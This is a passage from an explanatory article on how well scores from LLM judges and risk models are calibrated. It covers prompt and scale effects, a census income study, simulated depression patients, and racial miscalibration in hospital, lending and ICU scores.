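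Other details of the prompt also affect scores. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that rewording a prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, although agreement with human scores stayed much the same. According to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), scores can shift when the prompt lists the scoring criteria in a different order or labels the levels differently.

### Two answers that both get a 75

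A single printed score also hides how the model divided its probability among the possible numbers. Suppose a judge grades answers X and Y on a 0–100 scale, with these probabilities for each score:

| | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 77.75 |
| Answer Y | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 69.25 |

If the model always writes the most likely number, both answers get a 75. But X's other likely scores are mostly above 75, and all of Y's are below 75. If the model instead draws each score at random according to these probabilities, X gets the higher score 75% of the time, the two tie 20.5% of the time, and Y gets the higher score 4.5% of the time.

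Expected-value scoring uses the mean in place of the printed number:

expected score = sum of s × P(s) over all permitted scores s

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) ask the judge for a score on a finer scale than they need, such as 100 points instead of 5. They rescale the probabilities of the permitted scores to total 100%, take the probability-weighted mean (the expected score) and convert it back to the original scale. They also prove that two answers can get the same printed score but different expected scores, as X and Y do. The mean loses some information too, since putting all the probability on 75 gives the same expected score as splitting it evenly between 70 and 80.

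Wang and colleagues tested TrustJudge by comparing a judge's separate scores for two answers with its choice when it saw both together. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the scores and the choice conflicted in 23.32% of pairs under ordinary scoring and 14.89% under TrustJudge. The researchers count a tie in scores as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer ties.

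Expected-value scoring makes scores finer, but it does not calibrate them, because it uses no information about outcomes. Suppose X is an applicant's CV and only half of the applicants given the same probabilities succeed. The printed 75 is then 25 points too high, and the expected score of 77.75 is 27.75 points too high. Expected-value scoring also does not remove the effect of the scale. If a judge puts nearly all its probability on 7.0 on the 6.2–7.2 scale, the expected score still converts to about 80.

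Using the expected level does not always bring scores closer to human ratings either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) tested two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On seven sets of texts with human ratings, they compared the likeliest level with the expected level, rounded to the nearest whole level. The requests used to get the two levels also differed slightly in wording. For Jev, the expected level matched the human ratings significantly more often on four sets and never significantly less often. For the Decider, the expected level did better on two sets and worse on two.

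### Bunching near the top

Judges often score most answers within a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave twelve judges 5,000 pairs of answers, each with a known preferred answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8, but some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

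Bunching leads to ties. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and the worse one higher in 7.4%, with ties in the other 42.5%. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27.1%, while the better answer scored higher in 61.2% of pairs and the worse one in 11.7%. So the finer scale broke some of the ties, usually in favor of the better answer but sometimes in favor of the worse one.

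Scores can bunch together and still match outcomes, although Girrbach and colleagues call these bunched scores poorly calibrated. If nearly all applicants succeed, for example, well-calibrated scores will bunch near the top. Bunched scores are a problem for an employer because they distinguish poorly between applicants, and because small changes in them can greatly change who passes a threshold.

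Some models bunch their scores more than others. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, asked language-model judges to rate solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen judges gave scores mostly near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. On six of their seven sets of texts, however, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and all three language-model judges gave lower average ratings than people did.

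### Repeated runs

The same judge can also give the same answer different scores. Girrbach and colleagues ran each judge ten times at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, it should always pick the most likely one.) Even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most common score only 70–80% of the time, and some others did so 40–50% of the time.

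A temperature of 0 reduces this variation but does not always remove it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeatedly decide which of two answers was better. Two runs disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one test and 9.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran a GPT-4.1 judge at temperature 0 and found that the overall result moved by about one point, while the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Kim and colleagues also used a temperature of 0, so some of the movement between their scales may be this kind of noise, but noise would not explain the repeated 7.0s on the 6.2–7.2 scale.

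An employer can reduce random variation in a score by averaging several runs, but if the model tends to score a group of applicants too high, the average will also be too high.

### Order survives better than level

Rankings often stay similar when the scores themselves shift. Son and colleagues graded the same solutions with three prompts. One asked for a score from 1 to 10, another for a score from 0 to 7, and the third for a verdict on correctness. They averaged 64 runs for each solution, and the rank correlations between prompts were 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Single runs would probably agree less. Kim and colleagues found that eight models kept the same order on six scales, even though their average scores on Arena-Hard fell by 9.8 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales. Each model's result was an average over 500 answers, which is much steadier than one applicant's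 score.

A fixed threshold is more sensitive to the choice of scale. The Arena-Hard answers of GPT-4o-mini, one of the eight models, averaged the equivalent of 71.3 out of 100 on the 0–5 scale and 67.2 on the 0–10 scale, so they would pass a threshold of 70 on the first and fail it on the second. Changing the judge can shift scores more. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a set of answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64, so an employer who switches models may need a new cut-off for résumés.

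Updating a model can change both how high its scores are and how it ranks what it scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three models gave to research proposals. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly raised the scores, but it also replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals shared a single score, although the judge still wrote specific comments on each one. A new conversion curve can correct a general rise in scores, but it cannot separate proposals that all received the same score.

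## Income scores for people in the US census survey

Unlike scores for proposals and answers, scores for people can be checked against outcomes to see whether they were too high. This requires many people whose outcomes researchers already know. Cruz and colleagues (2024) found them in the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau collects information about some 3.2 million people. Their study was an early direct test of how language models score people. Newer models have long since replaced the 17 they tested, so the figures are out of date, but the same test works for any model.

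### One question about 160,000 people

Cruz and colleagues randomly selected 160,000 employed respondents over 16 from the 2018 survey and asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Of these respondents, 37% did. The survey records everyone's income, so no outcomes are missing. The models were given ten attributes: age, sex, race, place of birth, marital status, position in the household, schooling, occupation, type of employer and weekly working hours. The software package folktexts turned each record into short sentences such as "Age is: 50 years old." Cruz and colleagues also told the models that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018, because the right probability depends on the population.

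One of the two versions of the question was multiple choice, with "below $50,000" and "above $50,000" as options A and B. The score is the probability of the "above" letter as the next token, divided by the combined probability of both letters. If a model gives the "above" letter 45%, the "below" letter 30% and all other tokens 25%, the score is 45 out of 75, or 60%. Models tend to favor an option because of its position, so the researchers asked with the options in both orders and averaged the scores.

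In the other version, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the person earns more than $50,000. They ended the prompt with "0." and took the model's most likely next digit twice, so a 7 followed by a 5 gives a score of 75.

Income is a good test of calibration because the ten attributes don't determine it. Two people with the same occupation, age and hours can earn different amounts, and a good score has to reflect that uncertainty. A quiz with one right answer per question can hide a model's failure to express uncertainty. If a model is 100% confident in every answer and gets 95% right, its calibration error is only 0.05. If it is just as confident that people have high incomes when each has a 60% chance, the error is 0.40. More knowledge would help on the quiz, but it would not reduce the error on income, because the attributes don't determine who has a high one.

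For comparison, Cruz and colleagues trained two conventional statistical models, logistic regression and XGBoost, on data from 1.5 million other respondents. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each attribute and converts the total into a probability, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. The language models were given no such training data.

### Good order, wrong level

With the multiple-choice question, 14 of the 17 language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, but all 17 were far worse calibrated. Twelve had an ECE of 0.20 or more, compared with 0.03 for the regression. The lowest ECE among the language models was 0.14, from a small Gemma model whose AUC was only 0.62. In the table, which gives some of the results, accuracy is the share of people the model put on the correct side of $50,000, counting any score above 50 as "above."

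| Model | AUC, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice | Accuracy, multiple choice | AUC, stated number | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Yi 34B (tuned) | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
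| Gemma 7B (tuned) | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.74 | | |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.82 | | |

The tuned Gemma 7B is the most extreme case. It ranked people better than the logistic regression, but its predictions were right for only 37% of them. Predicting that everyone earned less than $50,000 would have been right for 63%. Nearly all of Gemma's scores fell above the threshold, so it predicted a high income for almost everybody, when only 37% had one. Its ECE of 0.61 is what a model would get by giving everyone a score of 98. The order of the scores still contained useful information, and a much higher threshold would have recovered some of it, but choosing that threshold requires data on real incomes.

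Larger models generally ranked people better, but they were not reliably better calibrated. The two versions of Llama 3 70B had the same AUC, but the base version was underconfident and the tuned version was overconfident. The base version's top answer had an average probability of about 63% and was right 70% of the time. The tuned version's top answer had an average probability of about 91% and was right 69% of the time. The other pairs were similar, with base models' scores close to 50 and tuned models' scores often close to 0 or 100.

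Cruz and colleagues then tested whether the models gave less confident scores when they had less information. They started the Mixtral 8x7B models with only two attributes, race and place of birth, and added two more at a time. Race and birthplace alone are poor predictors of income, so the scores should have stayed close to the overall rate of 37%. Both the base and tuned versions became less confident with fewer attributes, but the tuned model's scores still had a standard deviation of 16 to 41 points, compared with 2 to 6 for the base model.

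Adding attributes reliably improved how well most models ranked people, but did not reliably improve calibration. The base models' calibration tended to get worse, probably because their scores stayed near 50 while the added information separated people whose real chances were very different. An employer who adds more of an applicant's history to the prompt may likewise get a more accurate ranking without scores that are closer to applicants' real chances.

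Tuning generally raised calibration error on the multiple-choice questions, but the effect of post-training varies. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that when models sorted users' requests by purpose, the tuned versions were worse calibrated than their base versions in five of eight pairs and better calibrated in three.

### Asking for a number

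Asking models to state a probability made a large difference for some of them. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, close to the logistic regression's 0.03, although the language model had seen none of the 1.5 million training records. The prompt lowered ECE for eight of the nine tuned models (all but Yi 34B) and five of the eight base models, and raised it for the other three base models.

Stated scores ranked people slightly less well than token probabilities did. A model that states a number tends to use only a few round values, so many people get the same score, while token probabilities can take any value. With stated scores, GPT-4o mini's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.83, but its accuracy rose from 74% to 78% because more of its scores were on the correct side of 50.

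A low ECE on one question does not carry over to the next, even for the same model and survey. Cruz and colleagues repeated the test with four other outcomes. GPT-4o mini had these results:

| Outcome | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, stated number | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Has a job | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Moved home in the past year | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
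| Commutes for more than 20 minutes | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Has public health insurance | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

For each outcome, at least one model was very well calibrated, but it was not always the same model, and identifying it required checking the scores against the true answers. Some scores with low calibration error were also uninformative. For moving home, the tuned Gemma 2B had an ECE of only 0.02 with the stated-number prompt, but its AUC was 0.50. Its scores were about right on average but no better than chance at distinguishing people who had moved from people who hadn't.

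*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) offers part of an explanation for why a tuned model would state a better probability than its own token probabilities imply. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose between two options, with a 70% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second. It chose the first in all 200 runs, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Because the prompt contained those percentages, stronger evidence comes from their test on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys, where the model had to know the distribution. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different people, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real survey. When the researchers asked it directly for the distribution of answers, the figure was 22%.

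The census results fit this account. The multiple-choice score is the probability that the model writes a certain letter, and tuning tends to push that probability toward 0 or 100%. When asked for a number instead, the model can use what it has learned about how often people in an occupation earn a given amount, and it can assign a high probability to writing "0.6".

Stated numbers are not always the better choice. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* compared three measures of Gemma-2-9B's confidence when it rated the formality of texts. The ECE was 0.105 for the average probability of the tokens in its answer, 0.400 for its stated confidence, and 0.459 for the probability it gave to the answer being true. These results don't contradict the census results, because they concern a model's confidence in its own answers rather than predictions about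 other people's incomes. An employer who wants to know which way of asking works best for job performance has to test them on that task.

### Black and Asian respondents with the same chance

Cruz and colleagues also drew separate calibration curves for white, Black and Asian respondents, the three largest racial groups in the data. The two worst cases were the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B answering the multiple-choice question. Both models gave Black respondents clearly lower scores than Asian respondents who had the same real chance of a high income. The average difference was 17 points for Mixtral and 13 points for Yi.

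Suppose a Black respondent and an Asian respondent each have a 60% chance of earning over $50,000. With a gap of 17 points, if Mixtral gives the Asian respondent a score of 62, it gives the Black respondent 45, and only the Asian respondent passes a threshold of 50. A lender that used such scores to judge income would turn away Black customers who were as likely to have a high income as the Asian customers it accepted.

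The 17-point gap is a difference in score between people with the same real chance of a high income. The example of groups A and B instead compared the real chances of people with the same score. That gap is smaller when scores rise faster than real chances. If a model's score rises by 2 points for every 1-point rise in the real chance, for example, a 17-point gap in scores corresponds to an 8.5-point gap in real chances. In either case, a Black respondent with a score of 75 is more likely to have a high income than an Asian respondent with the same score.

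The other models had no gaps this large. Most of the tuned ones also scored Black respondents too low relative to the other groups, while some base models scored them too high. Asking GPT-4o mini for a number reduced both the overall error and the differences between the groups' curves.

Cruz and colleagues also compared the models by each group's average score minus its actual rate of high incomes. Leaving out the Gemma models, this difference was higher for Black respondents than for white and Asian ones in every base model, and lower in every tuned model. They suggest that the shape of the score distribution could partly explain this. Base models give nearly everyone a middling score, which is too high for low earners and too low for high earners, and a larger share of Black than of Asian respondents have low incomes. Tuned models give scores that are too extreme in both directions, so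 the effect reverses.

An example shows how far this can go without any difference in what a score means. Suppose people have either a 70% or a 20% chance of a high income. In one group, 60% of people have the higher chance, so the group's overall rate is 50%. In a second group only 10% do, so the rate is 25%. An overconfident model gives a 95 to everyone with the higher chance and a 5 to everyone else:

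| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate of high incomes | 50% | 25% |
| Average score, overconfident model (95 or 5) | 59 | 14 |
| Average score, underconfident model (55 or 40) | 49 | 41.5 |

The overconfident model's average score is 9 points too high for the first group and 11 points too low for the second. The underconfident model's average is 1 point too low for the first group and 16.5 points too high for the second. With either model, though, a given score corresponds to the same chance of being a high earner in both groups. For example, a 95 from the overconfident model corresponds to a 70% chance in each. The errors in the averages differ only because the groups contain different shares of high earners.

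So the reversal in base models is weaker evidence than the gaps in Mixtral and Yi that the same score means different things for different groups, because those gaps are between people with the same real chance. Cruz and colleagues note that the base models' calibration curves looked similar across groups.

The models did not seem to rely heavily on race. When the researchers shuffled one attribute at a time among the respondents, shuffling race lowered the AUC the least on average. A model's scores can therefore mean different things for different groups even if the model makes little direct use of the group label. The shuffling test is limited, though, because the AUC measures how well the scores rank people, not whether the scores are too high or too low.

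### Later tests

The census study covered one country, one survey and five outcomes. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) applied the census study's software to 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, in areas such as finance, medicine and transportation. It tested four tuned models, with scores taken from token probabilities. Across the datasets, GPT-4o mini had a median ECE of 0.24, the same as its ECE for income, and a median AUC of 0.72. Llama 3.1 8B had a median ECE of 0.17 and a median AUC of 0.71.

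In the census study, tuned models were overconfident, giving high scores that were too high and low scores that were too low, but Ren and colleagues often found that a model's scores were all too high or all too low, even when it ranked people well. Such a model has learned which attributes go with the outcome, but its scores don't reflect how common the outcome is. This error is easier to fix because raising or lowering all the scores removes much of it, but the user needs to know the actual outcomes for some people to decide which way to move the scores and how far.

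Ren and colleagues also could not tell from one task how well a model would rank people on another. They used different columns of the same dataset as outcomes, and for GPT-4o mini, 81% of the variation in AUC was within datasets rather than between them. This suggests that if an employer finds that a model can predict who will stay for a year, they still know little about whether it can predict who will perform well.

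Some outcomes are hard to predict even with recent models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had four models predict individual people's answers in two large surveys. On the General Social Survey, which covers the US, none did better than a table of each demographic group's usual answers. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, models that gave a single answer were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The study measured accuracy rather than calibration, but it shows that the good rankings for income don't extend to everything a survey records.

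Newer models are still not automatically calibrated. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna on two content-moderation datasets. Its ECE was 0.103 on one and 0.297 on the other, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Moderation scores rate texts rather than people, but in the census study too, a model's error on one dataset poorly predicted its error on another.

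Recent models can also be very well calibrated. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked language models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points on three sets of tasks. Each estimate was the average from five simulated experts, who saw the other agents' success rates and estimated the missing one.

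Those comparison figures helped the models set their estimates at the right level, and a prompt with a single CV has no such figures. But the models also needed the names of the agents and tasks. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and left only the numbers, the estimates no longer tracked the true rates, and on two of the three sets the correlation became negative. An employer could supply success rates for earlier hires in the same role, but Lorenz and Fritz did not test whether that would calibrate applicants' scores.

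Results are weaker without such help. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six leading models could estimate real-world quantities from fields such as healthcare and finance and state their uncertainty. The estimates were about as informative as five data points from the real distribution, but the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

### Simulated patients

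*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) examines how newer models represent demographic groups in mental health. Keough asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 to answer the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, as patients from 120 demographic groups. Keough then compared the 28,800 simulated responses with results from a national US health survey.

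Simulated patients have no real outcomes, so nobody can draw a calibration curve for them. But the averages show whether the level is right, and whether it is wrong by the same amount for everyone:

| Group | Average in the survey | Average in the simulation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

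Simulated patients in every group scored higher for depression than their counterparts in the survey. In the simulation, 18.2% of patients reached 10 points, the usual cut-off for treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. Part of the excess may reflect the age of the survey data, which ended in 2018, before a rise in depression. When Keough repeated the comparison with data from 2021 to 2023, the excess shrank by about one point but remained in every group. Part of the excess for low-income patients also comes from a mismatched comparison, because their descriptions mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Compared with real low-income adults on Medicaid, their excess is 4.21 points.

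The racial differences are small, but the simulation did not reproduce them. In the survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than white adults. In the simulation, they scored 0.13 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. That figure is an average across models that disagreed. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 both put Black patients about 0.2 points higher than white patients, while Gemini 3 Flash put them 0.39 points lower and GLM-4.7 put them 0.56 points lower. Subtracting four points from every score would bring the averages much closer to the survey but leave these differences unchanged.

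A separate correction for each race would have to differ from model to model. The errors for race, gender and income are also not additive, so the correct adjustment for a low-income Black woman is not the sum of the three separate adjustments. Keough found that corrections based on one characteristic at a time miss the average for a specific combination by about 0.4 points, more than the difference between Black and white adults in the survey.

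## Hospital and loan scores that meant different things by race

Hospitals and lenders scored people long before language models existed, and they keep records of what happened afterwards. In one US hospital system, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At an online lender, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate. In intensive care units, Black patients died less often, relative to their predicted risk, than white patients. The causes differ, and the error does not always disadvantage the same group.

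### A good prediction of the wrong thing

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital, using a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

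The score is not a percentage, so the researchers compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, and found that Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher.

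However, the developers had trained the score to use insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year. Black and white patients with similar scores had nearly equal costs, so an analyst who checked the score only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

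Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transportation, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' behavior could all contribute, but they cannot separate these causes with their data. Whatever the cause, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same expected costs, and so the same score.

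This problem is called label bias, which Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) define in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* as a systematic error in how the recorded outcome (the "label") measures the outcome of interest. They give arrests as another example, since people who behave the same way may face different chances of arrest depending on where they live.

The employer's one-year review could have the same flaw. Suppose that only people who do good work get good reviews, but managers recognize all the good work in group A and only 80% of it in group B. If 60% of applicants with a score of 60 get a good review in each group, the score is calibrated for reviews in both. But 60% of these applicants in group A did good work, compared with 75% in group B. Comparing scores with reviews can't reveal this difference, because the error is in the reviews. Obermeyer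 and colleagues warn that racial and gender biases affect both supervisors' ratings and past hiring decisions, the two outcomes that hiring algorithms usually predict.

### Changing the outcome

To see how the gap affected enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a real score would probably not achieve it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was supposed to predict.

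A more realistic test was to train new scores on the same kind of data, again without race, and change only the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients who ranked highest on each score. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the score predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
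|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three scores were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first score to the last.

Doctors who saw the original scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each score level, at the same rates as the doctors did, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level.

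The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs. Under the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The new version reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Developers often have no data on the outcome they care about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that in such cases, giving a model less information can sometimes improve it. They trained two models to predict costs, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients who would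 have at least three chronic diseases in the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

Suppose two patients are equally sick today, but one had higher medical costs last year. That patient will probably cost more next year too, so past costs improve predictions of future costs. But the difference may come from easier access to care, in which case it is a poor guide to who needs more help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models. Leaving out an input improves predictions of the real outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, higher values of that input go with higher values of the recorded outcome but lower values of the real one, or the reverse. Without data on the real outcome, developers have to rely on assumptions to judge whether an input meets this condition.

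### A loan score that did not use race

A default is a more direct outcome than a medical bill, because lenders care about repayment itself. Scores can still mean different things for different groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large online lending platform made in 2019. An algorithm decided who got a loan and at what interest rate, without human involvement. US fair-lending law prohibits using race or gender in these decisions.

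The first sign of a problem was that loans to Black borrowers earned an annual return of 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender wanted higher returns on riskier loans, and its average target for Black borrowers was among the highest, so it had not chosen to earn less from them. The gap remained when Coots and colleagues simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer, so differences in how people shop for loans did not seem to explain it either.

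The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues could not compare them with actual defaults. Instead, they trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. It was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It also slightly overestimated the risk for women.

Because a reconstructed score might have errors that the original does not, Coots and colleagues checked the lender's own score indirectly by comparing borrowers who paid the same interest rate. The lender charged more when it saw more risk, so these borrowers should have had similar scores. Among borrowers with the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This suggests that the same estimate meant a higher risk for Black borrowers, but it cannot show how far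 off the lender's estimates were, because an interest rate is not a probability.

A score that ignores race can be wrong in either direction. The loan score's error let Black borrowers pay less interest than their actual risk implied, while the hospital score's error kept Black patients out of a program they needed.

To see how leaving out group information causes such errors, suppose 1,000 people submit loan applications that look identical. The application has no question about whether relatives would help with payments in an emergency. Applicants with this support have a 10% chance of default, and those without it have a 20% chance.

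| | Majority group | Minority group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With family support | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Defaults | 96 | 34 | 130 |
| Actual default rate | 12% | 17% | 13% |
| Score without group information | 13% | 13% | 13% |

A model given only the applications has to give everyone the same score, and the best single score is 13%. That score is calibrated for all borrowers together, but it is 4 points too low for the minority group and 1 point too high for the majority group. The error is smaller for the majority group because it makes up most of the data, so the overall rate is close to its own. If the minority group had more family support than the majority, the score would be too high for the minority group instead.

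If the model also used each borrower's group, it could give scores of 12% and 17%, which would be calibrated in both groups. Data on who had family support would be better still. The model could then give scores of 10% and 20%, which would be right for both groups, and adding group membership would not improve them.

Coots and colleagues mention informal support of this kind as one possible cause of the lender's error, but they could not determine the actual cause. When they added race and gender to their model, it became well calibrated for every group. Its AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who looked only at ranking would have seen no reason to include them. They estimate that a lender using the new model, which the law would not allow, would approve about 3 percentage points fewer Black applicants and charge Black borrowers 0.8 points more interest on average.

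The audit's data have two weaknesses. The platform had to estimate borrowers' race from their names, which may make racial differences look smaller than they are. As in most lending data, only people who received loans could default.

Leaving out race does not always cause miscalibration. The hospital score did not use race either, and it matched costs closely in both groups. Calibration depends on whether the inputs capture the relevant differences between groups. Removing names and photographs from CVs may stop a language model from reacting to them, but it does not ensure that a score of 75 means the same thing for every group.

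### Better ranking with worse calibration

The APACHE IV score estimates the probability that a patient in intensive care will die in the hospital. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested it on the freely available part of eICU, a large US database. The score ranked patients by risk better among African American patients than among white patients, with a noticeably higher AUC. But its predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients.

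To compare the two effects, Flores and colleagues measured how accurate decisions based on the scores would be, on average, across a range of death rates, before and after recalibrating the scores separately for each group. For African American patients, the accuracy lost to miscalibration outweighed the benefit of the score's better separation of patients who died from those who survived.

This was mainly a demonstration of the method. About a tenth of the patients were African American, and about a tenth of all patients died, so the result is based on few deaths. Flores and colleagues say the public sample is too small to support a conclusion. In the full database, the calibration gap was in the same direction but much smaller.

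*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) provides firmer evidence from a test of APACHE IVa, a closely related version of the score, on 122,919 admissions in the full database.

| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Actual deaths per 100 predicted | 67 | 76 | 73 | 77 |

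The score predicted too many deaths in every group, and the excess was largest for Black patients. As with groups A and B, applying one correction to everyone would not solve this. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.75 would still leave the score predicting about 12% too many deaths among Black patients.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested another score, OASIS, on about 44,000 admissions to a Boston hospital. It again predicted too many deaths for Black patients, with about 67 actual deaths per 100 predicted, compared with 81 for white patients. This time the AUC was slightly lower for Black patients (0.75 against 0.76), so the evidence for the calibration gap is stronger than the evidence that the scores rank Black patients more accurately.

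The gap could affect who gets treatment. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some US guidelines proposed using a severity score called SOFA to help decide who should get scarce intensive care. Sarkar and colleagues found that Black patients at several SOFA levels also died less often than white patients at the same level. A doctor who relied on such scores might withhold treatment from a Black patient whose chance of survival was better than the score indicated. The same error could make a unit with mostly Black patients seem to provide better care than it does, because fewer of its patients would die than predicted.

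Nobody knows exactly why the scores behave this way. Death rates may have fallen since the scores were developed, but that should have affected all groups about equally. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the same measurements can reflect different changes in health. For example, a patient whose kidney function is always poor may look acutely ill on a blood test even though little has changed. They also note that about 70% of the patients used to develop APACHE IVa and OASIS were white.

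### When treatment changes the outcome

Another possible explanation is that patients received different treatment. If a score correctly predicts that a patient will probably die and doctors then save the patient, the records show a survivor with a high predicted risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) explains how this can make a well-calibrated score seem to overestimate risk in one group.

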